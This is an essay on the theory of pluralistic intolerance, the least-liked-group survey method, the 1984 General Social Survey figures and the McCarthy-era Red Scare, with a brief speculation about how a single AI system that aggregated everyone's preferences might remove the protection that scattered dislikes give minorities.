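# Pluralistic intolerance: does disagreement about whom to repress protect minorities, and would a single AI system end that protection?

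## The argument that scattered intolerance protects minorities

Pluralistic intolerance is a state of opinion in which many people are intolerant but direct their intolerance at different groups. The American political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus developed the theory in *Political Tolerance and American Democracy* (1982). They thought that Americans were probably as intolerant as ever and that only the targets had changed. In their view, unpopular minorities were fairly safe because people disagreed about which minority to repress. The argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to become more tolerant. But it depends on how a society turns opinions into decisions, and it may no longer hold if a single AI system does this.

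Political tolerance here means the willingness to let people one dislikes or opposes exercise ordinary civil liberties, such as making a speech or holding a rally. Sniderman (2023), in *Political Realism*, uses the phrase "put up with". Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1979), in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance*, write that tolerance presumes an objection to a group or an idea. Someone who does not object to atheists, for example, is not showing tolerance by letting one speak. This definition led to the least-liked-group method of measuring tolerance, in which interviewers ask people which group they like least and then what rights they would allow that group. Earlier researchers had chosen the groups themselves, mostly from the left, so they counted many people as tolerant who simply did not mind communists.

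Philosophers distinguish tolerating something from only enduring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a tolerant person objects to something but has reasons for accepting it that outweigh the objection. Toleration must also be voluntary, so a person who would gladly ban a group but lacks the power is only enduring it. Pluralistic intolerance leaves many people in that position.

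A target is a group whose rights some people want to restrict, and its faction is the people who most want to restrict those rights. Intolerance is focused when most intolerant people pick the same target, as intolerant Americans did with communists in the 1950s.

1. Many people would restrict the rights of at least one group.
2. They name different groups, so each target faces only a small faction.
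3. To restrict a group's rights in a democracy, a faction needs a majority, or at least a coalition large enough to move the legislature.
4. No faction is that large, and the people outside it have other enemies and no reason to help.
5. So each group keeps its rights, without anyone having come to like it.

Stevens (2019), in *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism*, says that repression lacks a "critical mass" of people who demand the same restriction. Sniderman, who prefers a different approach to studying tolerance, sums up the three political scientists' conclusion more bleakly, saying that Americans are saved only by the happenstance that they disagree about whom they dislike most. The protection is indeed accidental, since nobody designed it or is committed to maintaining it.

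Step 3 is the most doubtful. A small group of politicians can restrict a minority's rights without waiting for the public, and Gibson concluded in *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare* that elites, more than the masses, were responsible for the repressive laws that American states passed in those years. The argument addresses repression driven by public opinion, so it gives much less reason to expect protection from repression that elites initiate.

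### Voltaire and Madison

The idea is much older than the surveys. The French writer Voltaire took refuge in England in 1726 and was struck by how many religious sects lived there side by side. In *Letters on the English* (1733), he reported that their preachers mostly hated one another, yet the sects got on sociably. At the Royal Exchange in London, Jews, Muslims and Christians traded as if they shared a religion and called only bankrupts infidels. Voltaire attributed this to the number of religions. With one, the government might well become arbitrary, and with two "the people would cut one another's throats", but with a multitude everyone lived in peace.

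Voltaire's own evidence fits this line badly. In the preceding letter, he writes that nobody could hold public employment in England or Ireland without professing membership of the Church of England, and that less than a twentieth of the nation stood outside it, so there was one very large sect and many tiny ones. Dissenters, the Protestants outside the established church, were not killed for their religion and kept all but a few of their meeting-houses, but they lacked equal rights. Quakers, for example, could not sit in Parliament because they would not swear the oath. Voltaire also says that religious rage had ended with the civil wars, so exhaustion, rather than the number of sects, may have kept the peace.

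James Madison gave the idea its political form. In 1787 and 1788 he was writing newspaper essays to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the new US Constitution, and one worry was that a majority would use a popular government to oppress everyone else. *Federalist* 10 defines a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of others. (This definition is wider than the one used here, because the victims need not be a disliked group and could be, for example, creditors.) A minority faction is a nuisance, but the majority can defeat it "by regular vote". The danger is a majority faction, which Madison thinks can be stopped in only two ways: by preventing most people from having the same passion at the same time, or by preventing them from acting on it together.

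A large republic helps with both. If you "extend the sphere", in Madison's phrase, you take in more parties and interests, and a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading anyone's rights. Even if it does, its members will find it harder "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison", because they live far apart and because people with dishonourable plans distrust one another more as their number grows. The first mechanism is what is now called pluralistic intolerance. The second is different because it would protect even a minority that most people disliked, as long as those people never found out how many they were.

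Three months later, in *The Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay that Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written, Madison compared this remedy with the alternative. A society can protect a minority by creating "a will in the community independent of the majority", such as a hereditary ruler, or by containing so many kinds of citizen that an unjust majority becomes very improbable. Madison thought the independent will a "precarious security", because a power that does not answer to society may side with the majority or turn on everyone. He therefore argued that a multiplicity of interests had to protect civil rights, just as a multiplicity of sects protected religious rights. He expected small societies to protect minorities less well, and predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, majorities would oppress others so often that people would soon call for a power independent of them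 all.

### A hundred citizens and five groups

For example, a society might have 100 citizens and five disliked groups, each small enough to leave out of the count. Each group is the one that a different 20 citizens like least. Those 20 would ban its meetings but would rather leave the other four groups alone. Every citizen is intolerant, but only 20 would support banning any one group's meetings, and a majority requires 51.

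The outcome depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Four such rules matter in the cases below.

- Under a majority vote on one measure, citizens vote yes or no on a single restriction. It passes if more than half of those voting say yes.
- Under a majority vote on a package, citizens vote yes or no on several restrictions at once. All of them pass or none does.
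- Under the Borda count, each citizen ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. The option with the most points wins.
- Under the sum of intensities, each citizen gives a number for how strongly he or she favours a measure, negative for opposition. The measure passes if the total is above zero.

A vote on banning A's meetings fails by 20 to 80, provided the 80 turn up. If they stay at home because A doesn't concern them, 20 votes are enough to pass the ban. With everyone's opinions unchanged, a package that bans A, B and C can pass by 60 to 40 if the members of each faction want their own ban more than they mind the other two.

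Suppose the citizens use a Borda count to choose among six options, the five bans and leaving everyone alone. Each citizen ranks the ban on his or her own target first, leaving everyone alone second, and the other four bans below that. Leaving everyone alone then gets 4 points from each of the 100 citizens, for a total of 400. If the citizens spread their lower rankings evenly, each ban gets 100 points from its own faction and 120 from everyone else, for a total of 220. Leaving everyone alone wins by a wide margin, so no minority is repressed.

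Scattered intolerance may not protect a minority if the decision is made by adding up how strongly each citizen feels. Suppose 20 of 100 citizens hate group A and each rate a ban on it +10, while the other 80 mildly oppose the ban and each rate it −1. The total is 200 minus 80, so the ban passes although four in five citizens oppose it. If the 80 had felt a little more strongly and rated it −3, the ban would have failed by 40.

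### What the argument needs

The example is safe under an ordinary vote because of some convenient assumptions, and real societies may not supply them.

Scattered intolerance protects minorities only if people's dislikes don't overlap much. Asking people which group they like least doesn't show how many other groups they would restrict. Suppose each of 100 citizens would ban two of the five groups, with the choices spread evenly. Each ban has 40 supporters and still fails. If each citizen would ban three groups, each ban has 60 supporters and all five pass, though the first choices are as scattered as before. Gibson (1986), in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America*, found that the Americans who supported repression of left-wing groups also supported repression of right-wing ones. If that pattern is general, data on least-liked groups make minorities look safer than they are.

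Majorities can also form among people who share no hatred. Sniderman describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Norwegians said whether Muslims should be allowed to hold a public event. The researchers varied the topic, "Islamic values" or "conservative ideas about women", and the purpose, to explain or to preach. Only a minority opposed the event in three of the four versions, but two in three opposed it when the purpose was to preach conservative ideas about women. Most of the increase came from people who scored as tolerant. Sniderman reads this as a clash between two liberal values, and cautions that it is one experiment in one country. In a follow-up, 14% of Norwegians would rent a library room to Muslims who wanted to preach that homosexuality is a sin, and 19% would rent it to Christians for the same purpose, which makes plain dislike of Muslims a less likely explanation.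 So knowing which groups people dislike is not enough to predict how a vote on a particular measure will go.

The protection depends on deciding each measure separately. The package in the example passed because each faction voted for two other bans in exchange for support for its own, a bargain that political scientists call logrolling. Such bargains are still possible with separate votes, but they are harder to sustain because once A's enemies have their ban, they have little reason to turn out for the ban on B.

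Scattered intolerance protects minorities only if weak dislikes do not add up. In a vote on one measure, a citizen who finds group A faintly annoying can weigh that against A's right to meet and vote against a ban, so the annoyance has no effect on the result. If an official instead asks people to rate the groups, and restricts any group whose total falls low enough, the annoyance counts against A. Twenty ratings of −10 and eighty of −1 give A a total of −280, even though 80 of the 100 citizens would have voted against a ban. The ratings record those citizens' objections but leave out their reasons for accepting A, which are what made them tolerant.

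Voting by ranking can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 people have A as their first target and everyone else has A as their second. Suppose also that those 20 and 29 of the others rank leaving everyone alone last, while the other 51 still rank it second among all the options. A vote on banning A fails by 49 to 51, but under the Borda count the ban wins, with 369 points against 204 for leaving everyone alone.

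Finally, the argument depends on enforcement needing many people. A ban on meetings needs police to break them up, and usually somebody to report the meeting and a clerk to refuse the permit. If those people resemble the population in the example, four in five of them have no particular grudge against the target. Some will obey anyway, but others will ignore violations or put other work first. Gibson (1998), in *Putting Up With Fellow Russians*, notes that intolerant attitudes do not always lead to intolerant behaviour, and that such behaviour does not necessarily produce repressive policy. Some of the safety attributed to scattered targets may come from these gaps between attitudes, behaviour and policy, which would protect even a group that most people disliked.

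A single AI system serving everyone might break each of these conditions. One model, trained on the whole population's judgements, would decide which posts stay up, which applicants get an interview and which groups may book a hall. Its developer could collect every user's opinion of every group, so second and third dislikes would count too. One set of learned numbers would produce all the decisions, making them close to a package that nobody voted on item by item. The training data would include distaste too mild to have made anyone vote. The system would also carry out its own decisions, with no clerk who might choose not to enforce them. Madison's second safeguard would be lost too, because people who share a dislike would no longer need to find one another or learn how many they are; training would combine their judgements anyway. How much of this happens depends on the aggregation rule,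 which the developer chooses, knowingly or not. The developer could also fix certain rights in advance, regardless of users' preferences. That would be a will independent of the majority, and Madison's objection to kings would apply to it, since the minority would be safe only as long as whoever controls the system wanted it to be.

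## The 1978 American survey that found scattered targets

The evidence that Americans disagree about whom to repress comes from a survey question that Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus devised in the 1970s. They put it to people in Minneapolis and Saint Paul and, in 1978, to a national sample. They concluded that Americans were about as intolerant as in the 1950s but no longer agreed on a target. Critics have disputed the method. They have also disputed what it can show about the safety of minorities, because a person who names one group as the worst may be ready to silence several others.

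### Earlier surveys asked mostly about the left

Most earlier researchers used questions that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer had written for a 1954 survey about communists and other nonconformists. When they repeated those questions in the 1970s, they got far more tolerant answers. In 1954, 27% of Americans would have let a communist make a speech in their community, according to NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 1984 the figure was 61%, according to *Education and Political Tolerance* (Bobo and Licari, 1989), which used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey that had adopted Stouffer's questions. Sniderman recounts that Stouffer had expected tolerance to rise because he thought social and technological change would bring more and more people to see that those with different values could still be good people.

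Sullivan and colleagues thought that the rise might have little to do with tolerance. Suppose that each of 100 people would silence only the group they like least. In the first survey, 80 name communists, so only 20 would let a communist speak. Twenty years later, 25 name communists and the rest name various other groups, so 75 would let a communist speak. A researcher who asks only about communists will report that tolerance has risen from 20% to 75%, even though all 100 people would still silence the group they like least.

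Asking only about left-wing groups could also make people who were friendly to the left look more tolerant than they were. Earlier researchers had found that educated Americans were more tolerant, and many hoped that the country would keep growing more tolerant as people spent longer in school. But as Bobo and Licari summarise the criticism, highly educated people were also friendlier to left-leaning groups, so it was easier for them to let a communist speak. When Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus let people choose their own target, the highly educated tended to choose right-wing groups, and education had only a small effect on how tolerant people were.

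### Letting people choose their own target

The idea that tolerance presumes an objection came from political theory. Bejan and Jones, in *Reconsidering Tolerance*, trace it to the theorist Bernard Crick. An interview using the least-liked-group method goes roughly like this:

1. The interviewer presents a list of controversial groups, some on the left and some on the right.
2. The respondent picks the group that he or she likes least.
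3. The interviewer asks what that group's members should be free to do. May they teach in public schools? May they hold public rallies? Should the government tap their phones?
4. The researchers combine the answers into a score, which is higher the more the respondent would allow.

One respondent may answer questions about the Ku Klux Klan and the next about communists, but their scores are comparable because each is judging a group he or she strongly opposes. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus therefore called the measure "content-controlled."

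The results depend on which groups the survey lists. Mutz (2023), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, notes that one study using the method listed the Black Panthers (a Black revolutionary party) and the Symbionese Liberation Army (a small left-wing guerrilla group) when both had recently engaged in violence. A respondent who would deny such a group a rally may be objecting to its violence rather than its opinions. American law also doesn't protect true threats, so denying the rally isn't clearly intolerant.

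The length of the list matters too, because a longer list can make targets look more scattered than they are. If a list has a single entry for "the far left", 30 people in 100 might choose it. If it has separate entries for communists, socialists and two radical parties, the same 30 people may divide among the four, so that no group seems to have many enemies, even though all 30 may be as willing as before to ban all four groups.

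### Why the rise looked illusory

Using this method, Sullivan and colleagues found that tolerance had changed little between the 1950s and the 1970s, contradicting much of the research at the time. Sniderman calls the result "devastating" for the first generation of researchers because it made their optimism look unfounded.

The comparison over time is weaker than the comparison between people. Nobody asked the least-liked question in 1954, so there is no earlier score. Claiming that intolerance stayed level therefore requires treating 1950s answers about communists as answers about each person's least-liked group. That is probably fair for most Americans of the time, but not for the rest. Someone who hated the Klan and had no quarrel with communists would have looked tolerant in 1954 because they were asked about a group they didn't dislike, which is the flaw Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus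 criticized.

Even if the rise in tolerance was an illusion, communists were safer. In the example above, the number of people who would silence them fell from 80 to 25. It makes little difference to a communist who wants to hold a meeting whether old enemies have become tolerant or have only found somebody else to dislike. The old questions were a poor measure of tolerance as Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus defined it, but they did show how many people would restrict a particular group, which is what that group's safety depends on.

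The three political scientists and Stanley Feldman then asked what makes some people more tolerant of their chosen target than others. *The Sources of Political Tolerance* (Sullivan, Marcus and colleagues, 1981) used the national sample to estimate a statistical model with many possible causes at once. How threatening a person found the group mattered, as did personality and commitment to general democratic norms. Social and demographic factors had no direct effect and little indirect influence. If perceived threat matters this much, a target's position can worsen quickly, because a frightening event can change how threatening a group seems much faster than schooling can change a population.

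### From scattered answers to a theory of safety

The 1982 book introduces the theory of pluralistic intolerance in a chapter on how Americans' targets were distributed. The three political scientists inferred from the scattered targets that minorities were safe. Mutz describes this inference as more controversial than their criticism of the old surveys, and it does go further beyond the data. Their survey could measure how intolerant people were and whom they liked least, but minorities' safety also depends on what people would do about the groups they had not named, and on who would turn up to stop a ban.

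People's choice of targets was related to their politics. Sniderman reports that liberals chose groups on the right, conservatives chose groups on the left, and both fell short in supporting the other side's rights. This was important evidence against the belief that liberals were simply more tolerant. It is also a problem for the theory of pluralistic intolerance, because it suggests two large camps, while the theory depends on there being many small factions.

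Suppose there are 52 conservatives and 48 liberals, and eight disliked groups, four on each wing. Each left-wing group is the least-liked group of 13 conservatives, and each right-wing group is the least-liked group of 12 liberals. A survey of first choices would show scattered dislikes, as in Voltaire's country with thirty religions, with no group named by more than 13 people in 100. But if each conservative would ban all four left-wing groups, the country is really like his one with two religions, and each of those groups would lose a vote by 52 to 48.

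### Dislikes that overlap

The main objection to the theory rests on Gibson's 1986 finding that the same people would repress groups on both the left and the right. Two people who name different groups as the worst still agree about whom to repress if each would ban both groups.

In the earlier example with five groups, the protection disappeared once each citizen would ban three of them, because every ban then passed. In general, if *n* people would each ban *k* of *m* groups, and the bans are spread evenly, each ban gets *nk/m* votes, which is a majority whenever *k* is more than half of *m*. With ten groups, the threshold is six.

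An even spread is the most favorable assumption. Suppose each of 100 people would ban two of the five groups, and 20 people name each group as their first choice. If the 80 people who did not name group A first all name it second, everyone would ban A. If the 20 who named A first spread their second choices evenly, 25 people would ban each of the other groups. A survey of first choices would give the same results in a society where second choices were also evenly spread and every ban failed by 40 to 60.

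If each of 100 people would ban only one group, they cast 100 votes for bans in all. Two majorities would take at least 102 votes, so at most one group can face a majority, and none does if first choices are scattered. In this case, the arithmetic supports the theory of pluralistic intolerance. As people add second and third bans, more groups can face majorities, up to any number below twice the average number of bans per person. At two bans each, up to three groups could face one.

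The pattern Gibson found is different again, because the same people would repress both wings. In an extreme version, 60 of 100 people would ban all five groups and the other 40 would ban none. Every ban would pass 60 to 40, even if the 60 split their first choices of target evenly, 12 to each group. If instead 40 people would ban all five and 60 would ban none, every ban would fail. In both cases, the minorities' safety depends on whether consistently tolerant people are the majority, not on how scattered the first choices are.

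So Gibson's finding undermines Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus's explanation of why minorities were safe, but it doesn't show that minorities were unsafe. It shows that willingness to repress the left and willingness to repress the right go together, which could be true whether a third of the public held both attitudes or two thirds did. To know whether a majority would have repressed any group, researchers need to ask the same people about several groups, whether or not those are the groups they dislike most.

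Interviewers for the 1984 General Social Survey did this with 1,473 adults and five kinds of people: atheists, communists, gay men, racists (people who believe that Black people are genetically inferior) and militarists (people who would abolish elections and let the army run the country). They asked whether each should be allowed to make a public speech, teach at a college and have a book in a public library. Bobo and Licari give the share of tolerant answers to each question. Subtracting that from 100% gives the share who would restrict the group, and adding the five shares for an activity gives the average number of groups a person would restrict.

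| Group | Would stop a speech | Would stop college teaching | Would remove a library book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheists | 31% | 52% | 34% |
| Communists | 39% | 51% | 38% |
| Racists | 41% | 58% | 35% |
| Militarists | 42% | 57% | 39% |
| Gay men | 29% | 38% | 39% |
| Average number of groups restricted | 1.82 | 2.56 | 1.85 |

There was no majority for restricting any of the five groups' speeches or books. The largest share against any group was 42%, and the average person would have restricted fewer than two groups. But the average person would have kept 2.56 of the groups out of college teaching, and majorities would have kept out four of the five. The majorities against atheists and communists are within the survey's margin of error, unlike those against racists (58%) and militarists (57%).

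These figures suggest that the protection varied with the right at stake. If the same people, with the same dislikes, had voted as they answered, they would have left all five groups free to speak but barred at least two, racists and militarists, from college teaching. Those bans would have passed even with a separate vote on each measure, which is supposed to be the safe procedure. But these are answers to an interviewer, and many people who would bar an atheist from a college post may never have done anything about it.

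Bobo and Licari also found a strong tolerance dimension across all five groups and all three kinds of activity. A person who would restrict one group was more likely to restrict the others, whether those groups were on the left or the right. This agrees with Gibson's finding, which came from different questions.

A short list of groups may even understate the overlap. In *On the nature of tolerance* (2005), Gibson answered two political scientists, Jeffery Mondak and Mitchell Sanders, who had argued that a person is either tolerant or not, with no degrees between. Using data from Russia and the United States, he argued that most of the people they had identified as uniquely tolerant had probably just not had enough opportunity to express their intolerance. He thought absolute tolerance, for all ideas however expressed, might exist but was too rare to matter much in practice. If he was right,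 people who would ban none of five groups are not dependable defenders, because they might still want to ban a sixth.

### People who tolerate on principle

Some critics drew a more hopeful conclusion from the fact that people's attitudes toward different groups are correlated. In the late 1980s, Sniderman and several colleagues proposed that many Americans consistently support the rights of very different groups, on principle rather than for reasons specific to each group. On this account, the public includes reliable defenders of civil liberties as well as people who would restrict almost anyone.

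Defending rights on principle would protect minorities better than scattered dislikes, which can fail if people outside a faction do nothing to stop it. Mutz mentions an objection that Sniderman and others raised in 1991, that people who tolerate the extreme left are unlikely to defend the extreme right. People who defend rights on principle would defend even a group that nearly everyone disliked.

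A survey can't easily show whether such people exist, because a principled answer looks the same as an indifferent one. A reasonable check is to look only at people with negative feelings towards the group. Bobo and Licari could do this for four of the five groups, because the General Social Survey also recorded whether respondents approved or disapproved of them. Education still had a strong effect on tolerance among these people. A good part of education's effect seemed to come from what Bobo and Licari call cognitive sophistication, which they measured with a ten-word vocabulary test. They suggest that schooling helps people have second thoughts about restricting the rights of those they oppose.

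A vocabulary test measures only roughly how people reason about civil liberties, and educated people may also be better at knowing which answer sounds respectable. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that education only makes people friendlier to the left. It indicates that at least some people would vote against banning a group they dislike, which is tolerance in the strict sense.

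In *Democratic values and mass publics*, Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock (2010) set out their objections to the least-liked method but don't reject it altogether. They call it the most imaginative rethinking of tolerance since Stouffer, "but possibly misleading", and think it valuable as a supplement to other measures. This seems about right for judging how safe minorities are. How someone treats a worst enemy is the hardest test of that person's tolerance, but a group's safety depends on how everyone treats it, including the many people who dislike two or three other groups more.

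### What defenders of the method reply

Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus claimed less for their measure than its later reputation suggests. David Lawrence, a political scientist who had measured tolerance in another way, criticised it in the *American Political Science Review*. In a letter headed *Reply*, Marcus, Sullivan and colleagues (1981) said that they did not consider their measure superior to his, only better suited to their definition of tolerance, and that researchers should choose the measure that fits their theoretical task. They also pointed out that they had asked about each person's second most disliked group and had included some of the older questions. But this still leaves people's third and fourth choices unknown, and if five groups are equally disliked, adding the third choices is what produces a majority against each group.

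Another defence is that the old questions go out of date. Mutz argues that atheists and communists no longer represent what Americans on either side find threatening, and that letting people choose their own target is less likely to become dated if researchers keep the list current. Heterodox Academy's *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3* applies the same reasoning to American campuses, arguing that the General Social Survey greatly overestimates tolerance because it asks about speakers who are no longer very controversial. Researchers comparing countries have a similar problem, because a group that alarms Americans may mean nothing to Israelis. Shamir and Sullivan, who studied both countries in *The Political Context of Tolerance*, consider letting people choose their own target ideal for such comparisons.

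Gibson's 1992 comparison, as Mutz summarises it, suggested that the two methods led to many of the same findings. Mutz thinks this was probably true in the 1980s, when the groups in the General Social Survey still matched Americans' main political anxieties, but may have stopped being true since. This is difficult to check because no continuing survey has adopted the least-liked method, so there is no long series of answers to compare.

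Even if the two methods agreed about who is tolerant, that would not settle the dispute over pluralistic intolerance. Educated people could score higher on both measures even if the results differed widely on how many enemies each group had. A better survey would ask every respondent about every group on a long list, including which restrictions they would vote for. It would also need to specify what each group wanted to do because, as Bejan and Jones point out, when people say they would limit a disliked group's political expression, it isn't clear whether they object to the group or to its behaviour.

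Some researchers ask whether people would support limits on every citizen's civil liberties, which avoids having to choose groups. This can identify people whose intolerance has no particular target and who would therefore vote for restrictions on everyone. The least-liked method may record these people only as opponents of whichever group they happened to pick.

Even a complete list of everyone's dislikes would describe only one moment. Shamir and Sullivan argue that people choose their targets through "social adjustment", roughly the need to get on with those around them, and that a different process governs how far they tolerate those targets. If so, targets may converge when a community settles on an enemy, without anyone becoming less tolerant by temperament. The political scientist John Mueller's *Trends in political tolerance* (1988) describes considerable swings in measured tolerance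 over half a century. It suggests that there may be no meaningfully measurable attitude to tolerance, although the public does seem to react predictably to news events. On that view, the scattered answers of 1978 may show mainly that no single group was dominating the news.

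## The American Red Scare: when most people feared the same group

During the second Red Scare, from the late 1940s through the 1950s, American governments and employers punished communists and suspected sympathisers. (A shorter Red Scare had followed the Russian Revolution of 1917.) The second is the standard example of focused intolerance. Almost every American would have restricted communists' rights in some way, and communists did lose many of those rights, as the theory of pluralistic intolerance would predict. But this doesn't show that public opinion caused the repression. Officials had created some of the means of repression decades earlier, and when Gibson compared the states, he found that repressive laws correlated with the opinions of community leaders but barely with those of the public.

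### A public that was willing but not worried

Stouffer's interviewers worked in May, June and July of 1954, when television was showing the Army–McCarthy hearings. The hearings arose from charges of disloyalty in the US Army made by Senator Joseph McCarthy, the best-known anticommunist in Congress. Two survey organisations carried out the interviews separately (Blum and Kalven, *The Art of Opinion Research*, 1956). Each interviewed more than 2,400 members of the public and about 750 community leaders. Together they completed 4,933 interviews with the public, 84% of those planned. The two organisations' results were very close, so chance in the choice of respondents probably had little effect, though both drew their samples in similar ways and may have made the same mistake.

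Each leader held one of 14 positions, such as mayor, bar association president or head of a large union. According to the archive's record of the survey, Stouffer's *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties Study, 1954* (1984), they came from cities of 10,000 to 150,000 people. They were local leaders, not the governors, members of Congress and FBI officials who ran the national campaign against communism.

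Several questions concerned "a man who admits he is a Communist", a wording that Davis reprints in *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*. They covered the same three activities as the 1984 General Social Survey: speeches, college teaching and library books. Stevens reports that only 2.3% of the public would have placed no restrictions on him. According to Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy Still with Us?*, 68% would not have let him give a speech. The leaders were about twice as likely as the public to say they would let him speak, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community Leaders Than General Public, Stouffer Says*. Since 27% of the public would have let him speak, that means about half of the leaders would have.

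These answers show that intolerance of communists was nearly universal, but not that it was focused on them. Blum and Kalven note that the public was only slightly more tolerant of atheists than of admitted communists, and that more than 80% would not have let an atheist teach in a college. Some of this hostility may have come from fear of communism, because anticommunists often accused atheists, socialists and pacifists of sympathising with the party. Even so, no national campaign to find and dismiss atheist college teachers followed, so majority support was evidently not enough to produce one.

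The public also worried little about communism or civil liberties. In another report on the survey, The Harvard Crimson said that only 1% of people listed communists or restricted civil liberties among their general worries. Three in ten could not name any member of Congress who was investigating communism, not even McCarthy. Stouffer wrote that Americans "do not lie awake nights worrying about either communists or civil liberties", and most of them felt free to speak their minds. Nearly everyone would have agreed to restrict communists' rights if an interviewer asked, but few seem to have been pressing for it. If repression needs a "critical mass" of people demanding it, the public may not have supplied one in 1954.

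### Loyalty boards, oaths and blacklists

The repression had a long history. According to *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* (Storrs, 2015), 35 states had laws by 1921 against sedition or "criminal syndicalism", a vague offence that legislators aimed chiefly at labour organisations. By 1936, 21 states required teachers to swear loyalty oaths. A congressional committee began investigating "un-American activities" in 1938, and in 1940 Congress made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government, which in effect criminalised membership of the Communist Party.

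The largest programme began in March 1947, when President Harry Truman ordered federal departments to screen their staff for disloyalty. It worked in roughly this way:

1. Employees swore that they belonged to no subversive organisation and explained any link to the groups on the attorney general's list. The list grew to about 280 organisations, very few of which did anything illegal.
2. A loyalty board asked the FBI to check an employee's name against its files, and sometimes to carry out a full investigation. Informants could remain anonymous.
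3. If the board found reasonable grounds to believe that the employee was disloyal, the department dismissed him or her.

Between 1947 and 1956, the boards screened more than five million federal workers. An estimated 2,700 lost their jobs and another 12,000 resigned. The dismissals, fewer than one in every 1,800 people screened, understate the pressure. Tens of thousands of others went through investigations before the boards cleared them. After Truman lowered the standard of evidence for dismissal in 1951, officials reopened at least 2,756 of the more than 9,300 cases that had ended in clearance after a full investigation.

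State and local governments and private employers copied the federal programme, and public universities revived their loyalty oaths. One researcher estimated in 1958 that about 20% of the American workforce had faced some kind of loyalty test. Union officers had to swear that they were not communists, or their unions lost the support of the federal labour board. In Hollywood, ten directors and screenwriters who refused to tell Congress about their politics spent six months in prison, and the studios blacklisted them for more than a decade. A 1950 booklet by private anticommunists named 151 people in radio and television, who found it nearly impossible to get work even though the booklet was full of errors.

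Espionage was a real danger. Storrs writes that more than 300 American communists passed information to the Soviet Union, chiefly during the Second World War. But many of the senior officials whose careers were damaged by the investigations were non-communists who favoured national health insurance, public housing or stronger labour rights. From 1950, heads of sensitive agencies could also dismiss loyal employees whom they thought vulnerable to blackmail, and the State Department and other agencies purged homosexuals. Focused intolerance therefore endangers people outside the target group, because a government can easily use the same boards, files and informants against others.

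### Testing whether the public was responsible

According to the elitist theory of democracy, unpopular minorities have most to fear from ordinary citizens, and political leaders help protect them because leaders are more committed to democratic values. Gibson and Duch, in *Elitist theory and political tolerance in Western Europe*, list the usual explanations for this commitment, including leaders' political upbringing and practical experience of politics. Stouffer's survey seemed to support the theory, since leaders gave more tolerant answers than the public on almost every question. Some historians explained McCarthy's rise in a similar way. Richard Hofstadter, for example, attributed McCarthy's popularity to the "status anxiety" of people who resented a more modern and secular society. Later historians found that Hofstadter had neglected how much congressional conservatives, liberal anticommunists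 and the FBI had done to organise the Red Scare.

Gibson tested the elitist theory by comparing states. If intolerant citizens were the cause, states with less tolerant publics should have passed more repressive laws. He scored each state's repressive legislation from 1945 to 1965, and used Stouffer's interviews to calculate how tolerant the public was in 36 states and how tolerant the community leaders were in 26. He then estimated how far each group's tolerance predicted repression, taking the other's into account:

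repression = β₁ × public tolerance + β₂ × leaders' tolerance + error

All the variables were in standard deviations, so the two coefficients are comparable. The coefficient for the public's tolerance was −0.06, close to zero. For leaders' tolerance it was −0.35 and statistically significant. If two states had equally tolerant publics but one had leaders who were a standard deviation more tolerant, the model predicts that its legislation would be about a third of a standard deviation less repressive. Gibson concluded that elites were mainly responsible for the repression and that the elitist theory needed substantial rethinking.

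Leaders could have done most of the repressing even though Stouffer found them more tolerant than other citizens. About half of them would still have refused to let a communist speak, and they were in a much better position than other citizens to get a law passed or stopped.

Gibson's conclusion, however, is stronger than his statistics support. Only one of the two coefficients, for public opinion and leaders' opinion, was significant, but the statistician David Freedman points out in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* (2005) that the difference between them was not. The data are compatible with the public and its leaders having had equal influence. Freedman also asks why the model contains no other causes, and why it treats the states as independent, an assumption that fails if legislatures copy each other's laws. Stouffer measured opinion only in 1954, years after some of the laws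 were passed, so the laws may have shaped the opinions.

A further problem, more important for the theory of pluralistic intolerance, is that comparing states can show only whether differences in opinion go with differences in law. If most people in every state were willing to restrict communists' rights, that willingness could have made repression possible everywhere without explaining why one state passed more laws than another. So Gibson's result is evidence against the claim that the public drove the repression, but not evidence that leaders could have repressed a group that most people were content to leave alone.

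The Vietnam War is a useful second case because Americans' hostility was by then shifting to newer targets. In *The Policy Consequences of Political Intolerance*, Gibson (1989) extended his research on intolerance and policy to the political repression of those years. Some of that repression did not depend on public demand. After the courts limited the use of sedition laws against communists, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover set up a secret programme to monitor and disrupt people he considered subversive. Storrs writes that its targets soon included participants in the civil rights, antiwar and feminist movements. Hoover didn't need a majority against any of them, or a bargain among their enemies, because the public did not know about the programme.

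### How public opinion restrains officials

If officials choose the target, scattered opinion can still protect minorities because repression may not win votes. Suppose officials in the society of 100 citizens are considering banning group A's meetings. If 80 citizens dislike A most, the officials gain votes from the ban. If only 20 do, the result depends on how strongly the other 80 object. If 30 of them care enough about A's rights to vote against the officials, the ban loses the officials 10 more votes than it gains. If only 10 do, the officials gain 10 votes overall, even though four in five citizens don't want A banned. Officials can also look for the disliked group with the fewest defenders.

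Some evidence suggests that politicians in the Red Scare responded to what they thought the public wanted. Storrs reports that accusations about communists in government helped the Republicans make sweeping gains in the 1946 elections, and that Truman set up the loyalty programme partly to neutralise those accusations. Lenz and Berinsky (2014) write in *Red Scare?* that politicians apparently stood by during McCarthy's campaign in part because they believed the public supported him. Politicians might have been more willing to oppose him if they had seen that voters were divided over whom to fear.

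The decline of the Red Scare also fits this account, but it fits others too. McCarthy's popularity fell markedly during the televised hearings, and the Senate censured him in December 1954. But the Republicans had won the presidency in 1952, so they had less to gain from calling the government soft on communism, and from 1955 a changed Supreme Court began to restrict the loyalty programme. Neither development depended on the public becoming more tolerant.

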